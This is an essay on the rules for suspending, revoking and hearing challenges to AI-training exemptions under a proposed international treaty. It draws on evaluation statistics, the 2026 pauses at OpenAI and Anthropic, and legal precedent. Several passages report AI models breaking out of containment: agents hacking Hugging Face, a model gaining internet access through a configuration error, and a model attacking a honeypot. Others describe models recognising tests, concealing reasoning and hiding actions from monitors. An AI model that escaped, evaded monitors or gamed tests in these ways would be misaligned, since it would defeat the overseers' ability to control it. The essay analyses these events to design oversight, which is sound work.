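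Salvador expects these rules to encourage accurate forecasts, because a developer that predicts too high pays for protections it doesn't need, and one that predicts too low risks a pause. A developer could get around this by submitting a range so wide that no score falls outside it. Salvador would allow wide ranges for novel models and narrow them during training. A treaty body could also base the security level on the top of the range, so that a holder that submits a wide range has to pay for more security.

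Even an honest, careful forecaster will sometimes be wrong. *Certified Safe* warns that some abilities appear suddenly and that current methods may not predict them. It therefore suggests running lightweight tests very often and the full set of tests at longer intervals. This catches sudden jumps, but testing so often also creates more chances for a false alarm.

### False alarms and missed dangers

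Luck affects every test score. Imagine a harmless model that solves 30 percent of hacking tasks on average, or 60 out of 200. On a lucky set of tasks it will reach the threshold of 71, and this happens about 5 percent of the time. Now suppose that inspectors test for five dangers at each of four checkpoints, making 20 tests, and that each has the same 5 percent rate of false alarms. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is:

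1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

So a treaty body that revoked exemptions on a single bad result would end almost two-thirds of harmless runs. It could cut the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.25 percent by raising the threshold to 79 tasks, which brings the chance for the whole run down to about 5 percent:

1 − 0.9975^20 ≈ 0.05

The stricter threshold misses more dangerous models. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 40 percent of the tasks on average. A model at that level would solve fewer than 71 tasks in about 8 percent of tests, and fewer than 79 in about 42 percent. Repeating the test works better than raising the threshold. If inspectors keep the threshold at 71 and require the model to reach it twice, on separate sets of tasks, false alarms are as rare as under the stricter threshold and inspectors miss far fewer dangerous models.

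| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 20 tests | Chance that one test (with its repeat) misses a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 71 tasks, once | 64% | 8% |
| 79 tasks, once | 5% | 42% |
| 71 tasks, twice | 5% | 16% |

Repeating the test also costs little, because inspectors do it only after a first alarm. A harmless run would have one first alarm on average. If training stopped for three days each time while inspectors repeated the test, the expected cost would be $7.2 million, or 3 percent of the run's budget. That is reasonable for a short pause, but a longer suspension should require the repeat test to confirm the alarm.

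Real checkpoints are not independent, however, because each one is trained further from the last and inspectors may reuse the same tasks. If those tasks resemble the training data, a harmless model may score too high at every checkpoint. If the errors are perfectly correlated, 20 tests of one danger are no more likely to produce a false alarm than one test, so the true risk of a false alarm lies between 5 and 64 percent.

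Shared errors also make repeated misses more likely. If errors were independent, the 79-task test would miss a dangerous model twice in a row only about 17 percent of the time. But if it missed the model because the testers were bad at elicitation, it will probably miss it again on a retest a week later. The model also keeps changing during the run, so an alarm that was false on day 40 may be true by day 50. A retest should therefore use the newest checkpoint as well as the one that raised the alarm.

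### Stopping rules and clinical holds

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Each time they check a trial's results, a striking difference between the drug and the placebo could appear by chance. With 20 evenly spaced looks at the 5 percent level, a useless drug has about a 25 percent chance of appearing to have an effect at least once. This is well below the 64 percent chance for 20 independent tests because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks.

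Researchers therefore write stopping rules before the trial begins. One common rule allows an early stop for benefit only if chance alone would produce such a result in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Rules for stopping because of harm often require weaker evidence, since continuing to injure patients is usually worse than abandoning a promising drug. The same asymmetry suits training runs, at least for short halts, because wrongly stopping the hypothetical run for a day costs $2.4 million, while a model that escapes could do far more damage.

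Many large trials also have an independent monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians. The committee sees the interim results, which are hidden from the researchers treating patients, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It can use judgement where the rule is too crude, for example when a few patients develop the same rare liver injury. A treaty body could appoint a similar panel for training runs and keep the test tasks secret from the holder, which could otherwise train the model to pass them.

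The panel would need to be backed by an official power. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a drug trial on clinical hold if the trial exposes patients to an unreasonable and significant risk, even if the company running it has done nothing wrong. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and it must reply within 30 days of receiving the company's full response to its concerns.

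Those deadlines would be too slow for AI training. *Certified Safe* notes that a single phase of a drug trial can last from a few months to four years. Thirty days is almost a third of the hypothetical training run. But a pause in training does no harm comparable to a hold on a drug trial, which can deprive sick people of treatment. A treaty body can therefore justify a brief halt on weaker evidence than the FDA would want, provided it must explain its decision within days.

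### Why a reassuring result may be wrong

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Safety training can make this harder, because the model may refuse the tasks. In a set of cyber tests where users tried to get around the model's restrictions, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who tested hacking skill with those refusals in place would rank Astra below Sol, although Astra is much better at hacking. Inspectors need a version without the refusals and help from the holder's best engineers in using it.

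A high score can also be uninformative. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Later checkpoints can improve greatly without changing a perfect score. OpenAI also suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The new set is harder to memorise, but it is so small that each flaw moves the score by five percentage points.

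Some dangers also take longer to appear than a test lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When employees used it, it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited use.

The hardest problem is a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a "honeypot", an opportunity to attack the surrounding security system instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the opportunity in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it is better behaved or that it has learned to spot honeypots.

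Even a model that cannot recognize a test may pass by luck. A model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of showing no misbehavior in 100 tests, but it would misbehave about 30,000 times in a million training exercises.

Inspectors can look for signs that the model recognises a test in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The company's September guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. They also advise hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to conceal its reasoning.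 A treaty could go further and provide that a clean result doesn't count as evidence of safety if the model mentions being tested in more than a small share of transcripts.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best recent evidence of how a company halts and restarts frontier training. They were voluntary, and most public information about them comes from OpenAI.

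Two events led to the August pause. The first was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The second was the later preliminary evidence about Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued.

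OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its isolated environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The company reported "great cost" without giving a total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the monitored computing, though this varies a lot between tasks.

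When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour of the hypothetical run costs $50,000, so a treaty body could reasonably demand the same rule for serious alarms.

The September pause followed another containment failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, but no easy route that also avoided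 the monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes the new setup as offline.

In both cases, the restart depended heavily on better containment. That is a lower standard than showing that the model would behave well, although in August OpenAI also used smaller runs to gather evidence about behaviour. It may be the right standard for training, since engineers often cannot correct a model's behaviour without training it further. But it makes the quality of the containment crucial, and OpenAI judged that quality itself.

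On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. Under an exemption, inspectors should verify such repairs before training resumes.

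Anthropic's experience was similar. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Evidently, a power to pause is still needed even when safeguards have been agreed in advance.

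### OpenAI's safety-case guidelines

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a different basis for deciding whether a run may continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal applies safety cases, which engineers write in older industries such as aviation, to models still in training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

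The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, and how it contains and monitors the model. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review. Another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer also needs a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a software flaw, undermines the case.

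This last rule would be valuable in a treaty because inspectors would only have to prove that the holder's argument for a model's safety no longer worked, not that the model was dangerous. The automatic pause is also safer than MIRI's rule, which treats silence as approval.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not pre-training, which takes up most of the hypothetical run. OpenAI was still implementing them internally when it published them, and everyone with a veto works for the company. A treaty body would have to extend the safety case to pre-training and give an inspector a veto too.

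### Whether a bad result should end the exemption

A holder that has done nothing wrong has a strong claim to keep its exemption. It spent $96 million by day 40 relying on a permission it obtained honestly, and the result may be a false alarm or a fault that engineers can repair. OpenAI made repairs and restarted after its pauses, and even GPT-6.1 Astra left a base model that the company wants to keep training. Revocation would also discourage good testing, because a holder that runs its own tests has a strong incentive to put little effort into eliciting bad results if a bad score could lose it the whole investment.

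But an exemption is a judgement that a run is safe enough to allow, and that judgement can be wrong even if the holder is honest. American nuclear law doesn't require fault for revocation. The NRC may revoke a licence over conditions that would have justified refusing it at the start. Some of the problems that evaluations reveal may also be impossible to fix. If a model is learning to defeat every form of containment that the holder can build, more training will only increase the danger. An indefinite suspension would then have the same effect as revocation, and might be harder on the holder, who would keep paying for idle chips in the hope of a restart.

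A treaty body should suspend an exemption before moving to revoke it, similar to the FDA's approach to drug trials. The FDA can terminate permission for a trial because of an unreasonable risk, which is also a ground for a clinical hold, but it generally tries informal discussion or a hold first unless the danger is immediate and substantial. Emergency rules should separately cover whether the treaty body can halt a run before a hearing. Thirty days seems long enough for the holder to propose a remedy and for inspectors to test it, given that OpenAI made its September repairs in 11 days. The body could extend the suspension if the remedy looked promising.

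At the end of that time, the treaty body should ask whether it would grant the exemption today, knowing the result and allowing for any safeguards the holder can provide. If it would, training should resume under new conditions. If it wouldn't, and independent testers have confirmed the result, the body should revoke the exemption. Because the holder is not at fault, it should face no fine and no disadvantage in its next application.

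If a run's only problem is that it is progressing too quickly, lowering its compute limit is often less expensive than revoking the exemption. Suppose the model reaches on day 60 the capability the holder forecast for day 100. The treaty body has already approved a model that capable, so it can lower the limit and let the holder stop training there. The holder gets the model it applied for and saves $96 million.

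## Changed international circumstances

A treaty body may also want to end an exemption because of events outside the run, such as war coming close to the data centre or a rival state leaving the treaty. If the holder has met its conditions and the model has passed its tests, the event itself must justify stopping the run. A treaty body should be much slower to revoke an exemption over an event that only changes relations between governments than over one that makes the run more dangerous.

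### War, theft and new research

If fighting broke out 50 kilometres from the data centre in the invented run and the inspectors had to leave, soldiers could seize the latest checkpoint, and nobody outside would be watching the training. The holder's weights would also be exposed if thieves copied another developer's weights through a flaw in security software that both developers use, even though the holder's own staff had made no mistake.

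Suspension suits both cases because the holder may be able to patch the software or finish the run somewhere safer. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a state must normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. In an emergency, the state may move them for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. A similar rule for checkpoints would be more useful, since sending encrypted files to a second approved site is much quicker than moving 40,000 chips.

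Some new research can make a run more dangerous without making it larger. A better training algorithm published on day 50 doesn't strengthen the model being trained unless the holder changes the approved code, though someone could later use the algorithm to train the model further. A better elicitation method is a more immediate concern because it works on existing models. Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. Inspectors can try the new method on the latest checkpoint, and the treaty body can then treat the score like any other evaluation result.

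The draft also has a whitelist of techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. If the treaty body removes a technique from the list that an exempt run already uses, it should have to show that the technique makes that run dangerous before stopping the run.

### When a state breaks or leaves the agreement

If inspectors discover a secret training run in another member state on day 40, some governments will want to stop every exempt run. They can argue that the holder's government may now seize its model to compete with the violator, and that a government could quickly redirect any large cluster in lawful use. Others will want the exempt runs to continue. The holder's medical model is no more dangerous than the day before, and stopping its training would punish a developer that obeyed the rules and help the state that broke them.

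Finke (2026) raises a similar concern about rivals in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on when such an agreement should loosen or end. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and thinks the members should have time to stay ahead of it. Applied to exemptions, this reasoning would support letting exempt runs continue and perhaps making them larger. But every member could use the same argument, and the resulting exemptions could soon cause the moratorium to collapse.

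A rival's breach should therefore neither end nor enlarge an exemption. The treaty body can direct its response at the violator instead. Outside emergencies, Scher and colleagues' draft calls for measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before states resort to sabotage or military force. The treaty body should also check whether the breach has made theft or seizure of the exempt model more likely, and if so, it can require stronger security. It should suspend the run if the holder's government tries to take control of the model or keep inspectors out.

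Withdrawal from the treaty by the holder's own state is more serious. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke recommends only four months, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Under either rule, a 100-day run that began on the day of the notice could finish before the state left. The state might then leave with a model trained on 140 times the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft. The treaty body should suspend the run unless the state accepts arrangements that keep the model under international control after it leaves.

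Revoking the exemption would be premature because governments sometimes change their minds. As Finke recounts, North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, then reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many of the treaty's members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

### When the parties tighten the rules

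Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty body can lower the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

A smaller run of 5×10^23 FLOP on 1,000 chips would last about two weeks. If the ceiling dropped from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on day 7, the run would already have performed about 2.4×10^23 FLOP, all of it lawfully. Revocation would end the run permanently because of a limit that might be lifted a month later. Suspending the run for as long as the temporary limit lasts would be fairer. The larger hypothetical run has an exemption that already lets it exceed the ceiling, so lowering the ceiling would not stop it unless the treaty body also changed the exemption.

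The treaty body should also consider why the limit changed. If new tests show that models of this size can help people build biological weapons, the evidence may apply directly to the run. If governments instead agreed to a lower limit in exchange for a trade concession, the run is no more dangerous than before and can usually finish under the old rules. A later section covers transition periods for unfinished runs.

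### Why Article 62 does not settle the matter

A government that wants to abandon a treaty after a major upheaval may turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work. Article 62 allows a state to leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
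- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT)* describes the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances as a well-established rule of customary law that states may invoke only in exceptional cases.

The rule on changed circumstances governs obligations between states, so neither a developer trying to keep an exemption nor a treaty body trying to cancel one can rely on it. A flaw in security software could make one run unsafe without transforming any state's treaty obligations. If the treaty collapsed, the exemption holder could still need a permit under the national law that implemented the moratorium.

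Finke suggests that Article 62 of the Convention would most likely be invoked if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But members that wanted to preserve the treaty could reply that they had foreseen this, especially if they had adopted Scher and colleagues' draft, which allows action against states outside the agreement. An exemption therefore needs its own rule on changed circumstances. The Convention covers breach separately, in Article 60 (FCDO, 1980).

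Finke surveyed eight sets of international agreements, from naval limits to the Paris Agreement, and found no specific criteria for ending any of them entirely. He recommends an initial five-year term for an agreement limiting compute, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke judges possible conditions by their accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty and precedent. He doesn't set out a rule for revoking an exemption when international circumstances change, but these criteria are useful for judging one.

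The criteria of accuracy and verifiability also work well for revoking an exemption. An accurate ground tracks the danger of the particular run, even when somebody tries to manipulate it. Finke warns that an opponent of relaxing the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents, and a competitor could similarly spread a false report of a theft to halt an exempt run. Inspectors can verify that fighting has reached a certain town far more easily than that the world has become "more hostile". Sovereignty matters less here because a private developer has none, but the developer does risk the money it has spent relying on the permission.

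### How German law protects reliance

Germany has general rules on withdrawing official permissions from people who have relied on them. BMI's *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976), a summary from the interior ministry, explains that the German states' own laws largely repeat the federal Act word for word or refer directly to it. Section 49 of the Act covers permissions that were lawful when the authority granted them. The authority may revoke one for the future only if at least one of these grounds applies:

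- legislation allows revocation, or the authority reserved the right to revoke in the permission;
- the holder has not fulfilled an obligation attached to the permission;
- later events would entitle the authority to refuse the permission today, and keeping it would be against the public interest;
- a change in the law would entitle the authority to refuse it, the holder has not yet used it, and keeping it would be against the public interest;
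- revocation would prevent or eliminate serious harm to the common good.

Fighting near the data centre could fall under the third ground. The Bavarian version, Gesetze Bayern's *BayVwVfG*, requires new facts for this ground, so a new minister's dislike of the project should not be enough. Under the fourth ground, a change to stricter rules would no longer justify revocation once training had begun, and the authority would need another ground, such as serious harm.

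When an authority revokes a permission on any of the last three grounds, it must, on application, compensate the holder for losses from reliance that deserved protection. Suppose it revokes the exemption for the invented run on day 40, after the holder has spent $96 million, and the unfinished model is worthless. The holder could claim up to $96 million, but compensation cannot exceed the value to the holder of keeping the permission. If the finished model would have been worth $200 million and cost another $144 million to complete, the limit would be:

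$200 million − $144 million = $56 million

Section 48 deals with permissions that were unlawful from the start. A holder who obtained one by deception, or by giving substantially incorrect information, can't claim protection for having relied on it. *Vorlesung Verwaltungsrecht I 07*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bamberg, explains that incorrect information is enough even if the applicant didn't lie, much as in the North Anna case. The notes add that revoking a lawful permission is harder because the holder's reliance deserves more protection.

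A treaty could adopt the distinction between innocent and culpable holders, but it would need a shorter deadline. The German authority has a year to act after it learns the relevant facts, which is more than three times the length of the hypothetical run. The treaty would also have to stop its governing body from reserving a broad right to revoke in every exemption, because the body could then rely on the first ground and avoid paying compensation. The body should be able to reserve the right only for specific events, and should still have to compensate an innocent holder.

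### Export licences for Huawei and Israel

Governments often have to reconsider export licences because of events abroad, even when the exporter has done nothing wrong. In 2019, the United States placed Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, on a trade restriction list, so its suppliers needed special licences. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had revoked eight of these licences since the start of 2024 (Alper, 2024). The department did not name the suppliers, but Reuters had learned that Qualcomm and Intel were among those that lost licences.

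The department's public explanation was vague, citing "a constantly changing threat environment and technological landscape" (quoted in Gamecytus, *US government revoked eight Huawei export licenses in 2024*, 2024). The revocations apparently took effect immediately, according to *Qualcomm and Intel can't sell chips to Huawei anymore, report claims*, a news item based on the Reuters reporting. Alper mentions no challenge by a supplier.

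Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 export licences for Israel on 2 September 2024, with effect from the same day, according to the UK Government's *UK suspends around 30 arms export licences to Israel*. The UK Government's *Statement from the Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2024) cited a clear risk that Israel might use the items in serious violations of international humanitarian law in Gaza. The government published a summary of its assessment and said that it would notify the affected exporters and might later reinstate the licences. It left in place licences for items not meant for military use in the conflict, such as parts for trainer aircraft.

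The government made an exception to the suspension for parts going into the international supply pool for F-35 fighter jets, saying it could not stop Israel from receiving them without disrupting the whole programme. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception in court. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025), more than 14 months after the suspension. It held that the executive must decide whether national security outweighs concerns about Israel's compliance with the law.

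The Al-Haq case suggests that courts may be reluctant to examine foreign policy decisions closely and may rule too late to affect a 100-day run. A holder would need a treaty rule that limits the decision from the start. The case doesn't show how a court would treat an exporter that wanted its licence back, because Al-Haq wanted a broader suspension.

### Safeguards against political use

The main objection to allowing revocation because of external change is that a government could use it to hurt a rival's developer. Both export decisions came amid political pressure. Alper describes Republican members of Congress pushing for tougher action against Huawei after it released a phone with an advanced Chinese chip. Cyprus Mail's *UK suspends 30 of its 350 arms export licences to Israel* (2024) reports that some lawmakers in Prime Minister Keir Starmer's party wanted a firmer line on Israel after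 the party lost ground in areas with large Muslim populations. This pressure doesn't prove that either government acted for political reasons, but it shows why a government's stated reasons need checking.

A treaty body should have to issue a written finding that names the event, gives the evidence, and explains how the event makes this run more dangerous. The Commerce Department's reference to a changing threat environment would not meet that standard. Britain's decision would come much closer, because officials linked the suspended items to a particular conflict and left most other licences alone. Some evidence may have to remain secret. The lower court in the Al-Haq case issued both a closed and a public judgment, and a treaty tribunal could similarly review classified evidence in private and publish its conclusion.

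The treaty body should also treat similar runs alike. Britain suspended licences for F-16 components for Israel but spared most F-35 parts, and Amnesty International UK criticised the exception as "a blank cheque" for the F-35 programme. The government made the exception because a suspension would cause harm elsewhere, a reason unrelated to how Israel might use the parts. A treaty body might be tempted to make a similar exception for a run that a powerful state favours. It should allow an exception only if stopping the run would cause serious harm, publish its reasons, and require extra security while the run continues.

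A higher voting threshold for revocation would make it harder for one hostile government to end a run, but it could also keep a dangerous run going. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council's proactive decisions need the agreement of both its first members, the United States and China. Either country could therefore stop the Council from revoking its own developer's exemption, and neither could force the Council to revoke the other's. The draft also requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins, so either country could block a run for political reasons. The website version instead treats silence as approval.

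Suspending a run before revoking its exemption leaves time to test the finding, but a rival could also push for a suspension for political reasons, since the delay alone might satisfy it. A 30-day halt would cost the exemption holder in the invented example $72 million. The treaty body should have to publish its finding, or at least an unclassified summary, within a few days. If it can't support the finding, it should let training resume and pay for the idle chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council's members fund the treaty body, so the governments that backed an unjustified suspension would share that cost.

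## Notice, a chance to correct, and a hearing before revocation

A treaty body can be wrong about any ground for revocation. It might misread a log, trust a flawed test or believe a false report of a theft, and the holder is often best placed to spot the mistake. A fair procedure therefore gives the holder the facts and a chance to answer before the exemption is revoked. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a commentary on the US Constitution, explains that such rules are meant to protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses, not from every loss. It lists notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal as the core requirements.

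Article IV of MIRI's draft provides for neither, so the closest guidance comes from American law on benefits, jobs and licences. That law would bind an American agency that cancelled a developer's domestic permit because an international treaty body had revoked the exemption, but it would not bind the treaty body itself.

Suppose on day 40 of the example run, inspectors find a machine in the training cluster sending data to an address outside the isolated network. They suspect that a manager opened the connection on purpose and want to revoke the exemption. The holder thinks a contractor left a maintenance link open by mistake.

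### When the right to be heard begins

American courts first ask whether the person has an interest that the Constitution protects. David Roth taught political science at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year appointment. The university told him it would not rehire him and gave him no reason or hearing. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that he had no constitutional right to either, because state law gave him no claim to a job after his year ended.

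The Court explained that whether the right exists depends on the nature of the interest, not its weight, so the $96 million the holder has spent by day 40 would not entitle it to a hearing. The wording of the exemption matters more. If the holder may perform 1.4×10^26 FLOP by day 130 unless the treaty body establishes one of several listed grounds, it has a claim to defend. If the treaty body may withdraw permission at any time for any reason, the holder may have only a hope. The second version avoids hearings, which some drafters will like, but few companies would risk $240 million on it, and a hostile government could exploit it.

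The U.S. Supreme Court added that the case would have been different if the university had accused Roth of dishonesty or barred him from every other state university job. A treaty body that annuls an exemption over a lie also accuses the holder of dishonesty, and it may bar the holder from future exemptions. The holder should get a hearing on that charge even if the run has already finished.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to American schemes for approving AI models (Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty). They advise legislators to define exactly when a developer's entitlement begins. They think courts are unlikely to recognise an interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, but that money spent on design before training could still create an expectation. For a training exemption, the simplest starting point is the day the treaty body grants it. The applicant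 may have spent heavily by then, but it knew the treaty body could refuse.

Mark and Scher also prefer licences that lapse unless the developer renews them on time, since an indefinite licence creates an indefinite entitlement. Their analysis of due process is mostly about restrictions on releasing models, and this advice is poorly suited to a run in progress. A developer whose release licence lapses still has a finished model. If a training exemption lapsed every 30 days, the treaty body could end the run on day 60 by declining to renew it, without having to prove anything, after the holder had spent $144 million. Roth's contract was not renewed either, but he was able to finish the year it covered. A single term that covers the whole planned run with some margin, such as 130 days, gives the exemption an end date without creating that risk.

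### The notice

The procedure starts with a written notice of the alleged facts, the ground for revocation and the action the treaty body proposes. Without one, the holder may answer the wrong charge, or the treaty body may change its case after the holder has answered. In the example, the notice should identify the machine, the dates, the outside address and the amount of data, rather than mention only "concerns about network security". The treaty body should also state that it alleges a deliberate breach of containment and is considering revocation, not just a suspension.

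A good notice can still reach the wrong person. MIRI's draft deals mainly with states, so a notice could sit unread at a ministry until the time to reply ran out, much as OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unseen for almost 36 hours. The treaty body should send the notice to named contacts at both the developer and the ministry, and start the reply period when the developer confirms receipt.

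Notice also warns a dishonest holder to destroy evidence. Inspectors should copy the network logs and the latest checkpoint before they send it.

### Access to the evidence

The holder needs the evidence itself because a summary can contain the inspectors' mistakes. If the inspectors matched the outside traffic to the wrong machine, the holder's engineers would probably need the raw log to discover the error.

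Evaluation results are harder to share because the test tasks have to stay secret. Inspectors could release the transcripts of, say, 20 of the 200 hacking tasks so that the holder's engineers could look for leaked answers and scoring errors. The inspectors would then have to replace only those 20 tasks.

Some evidence may come from intelligence services, which won't want to expose their sources. For example, in 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, revoked China Telecom (Americas)'s authority to operate transmission lines in the United States. The FCC relied on national security risks and on the company's breaches of the conditions on its authority. It also had classified surveillance evidence that the company, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned enterprise, never saw.

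In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the company challenged the revocation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The judges read the classified evidence without the company present, to check whether any of it might help the company's case. They found nothing that did, and upheld the revocation on the unclassified evidence alone. The FCC had also written in its order that it did not need the classified evidence to support its findings. The case is therefore weak authority for a revocation that rests on secret evidence. A lower court had ruled that the government did not have to disclose the surveillance material, but the D.C. Circuit vacated that ruling because the appeal had become moot.

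Judges who read secret evidence without the holder's input can recognise a document that plainly clears the holder, but they may miss an innocent explanation that any employee could give. For example, an intercepted message about "Friday's transfer" might refer to the payroll. A treaty could let a security-cleared advocate read the secret material and argue the holder's side. It could also forbid revocation unless the evidence disclosed to the holder is enough to justify it without the secret material. This second rule protects the holder better, though it would sometimes stop the treaty body from acting on a true tip. That drawback should be tolerable because inspectors have access to the data centre and can use a tip to look for evidence of their own.

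### Time to correct a breach

Section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, limits when an agency can begin proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence. The agency must first give the holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". The holder in the example could demonstrate compliance by showing that inspectors had approved the maintenance link, or achieve it by removing the link and letting inspectors check the network.

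The chance to correct protects a holder from losing its exemption over a slip it can fix in an afternoon. A careless holder could abuse this by breaking a condition, fixing the fault when inspectors notice, and breaking the same condition again a week later. One chance to correct for each condition would be enough for a 100-day run.

The agency does not have to follow the rule if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". In the China Telecom case, the FCC argued that national security would have allowed it to go straight to a decision on revocation. The D.C. Circuit thought the company had no effective answer to this. It also held that, if section 558(c) applied, the FCC had satisfied it by repeatedly inviting the company to propose safeguards. The company appeared to concede that no form of compliance would satisfy officials, since their objection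 came from a change in American policy towards China.

Almost any frontier training run could raise a question of public safety, so a treaty that copied this exception would give holders very little protection. The treaty should instead require its governing body to explain why giving this holder time to correct this breach would be dangerous. In the example, inspectors can disconnect the link within the hour, and if they then control the network, allowing a correction poses little danger.

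Applying the exception for wilfulness before the hearing would deny the holder a second chance on the ground that the manager acted on purpose, which the holder disputes. The treaty body should wait until the hearing to decide that question and have the link removed in the meantime. If it then finds that the manager did act on purpose, removing the link should not save the exemption. Even where an American agency can rely on one of the exceptions, the Constitution generally requires notice and some kind of hearing before revocation, apart from the emergencies covered in the next section.

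### What the hearing has to cover

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's licence and vehicle registration after an accident unless the driver posted security for the damages claimed. The driver got a hearing first, but officials would not consider who had caused the accident. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional, because liability was an important part of the scheme and Georgia had to consider it before taking the licence. The Court observed that a licence, once issued, may become essential to a person's livelihood.

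Georgia did not have to hold a full trial. The Court later described the requirement as a finding of probable cause to believe the driver was at fault, which officials can make fairly quickly.

Mark and Scher infer that an AI company may be entitled to a hearing on its degree of fault before it loses a licence. They find it unclear how *Bell* would apply if the agency acted for a reason other than fault, such as a model's capabilities. The reasoning in *Bell* seems to extend to that case, because Georgia's hearing was inadequate for leaving out a question on which the outcome should have depended. If a treaty body wants to revoke an exemption over a hacking score, the holder should be able to argue that the score is wrong, even if nobody accuses it of misconduct.

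### How much of a hearing the run deserves

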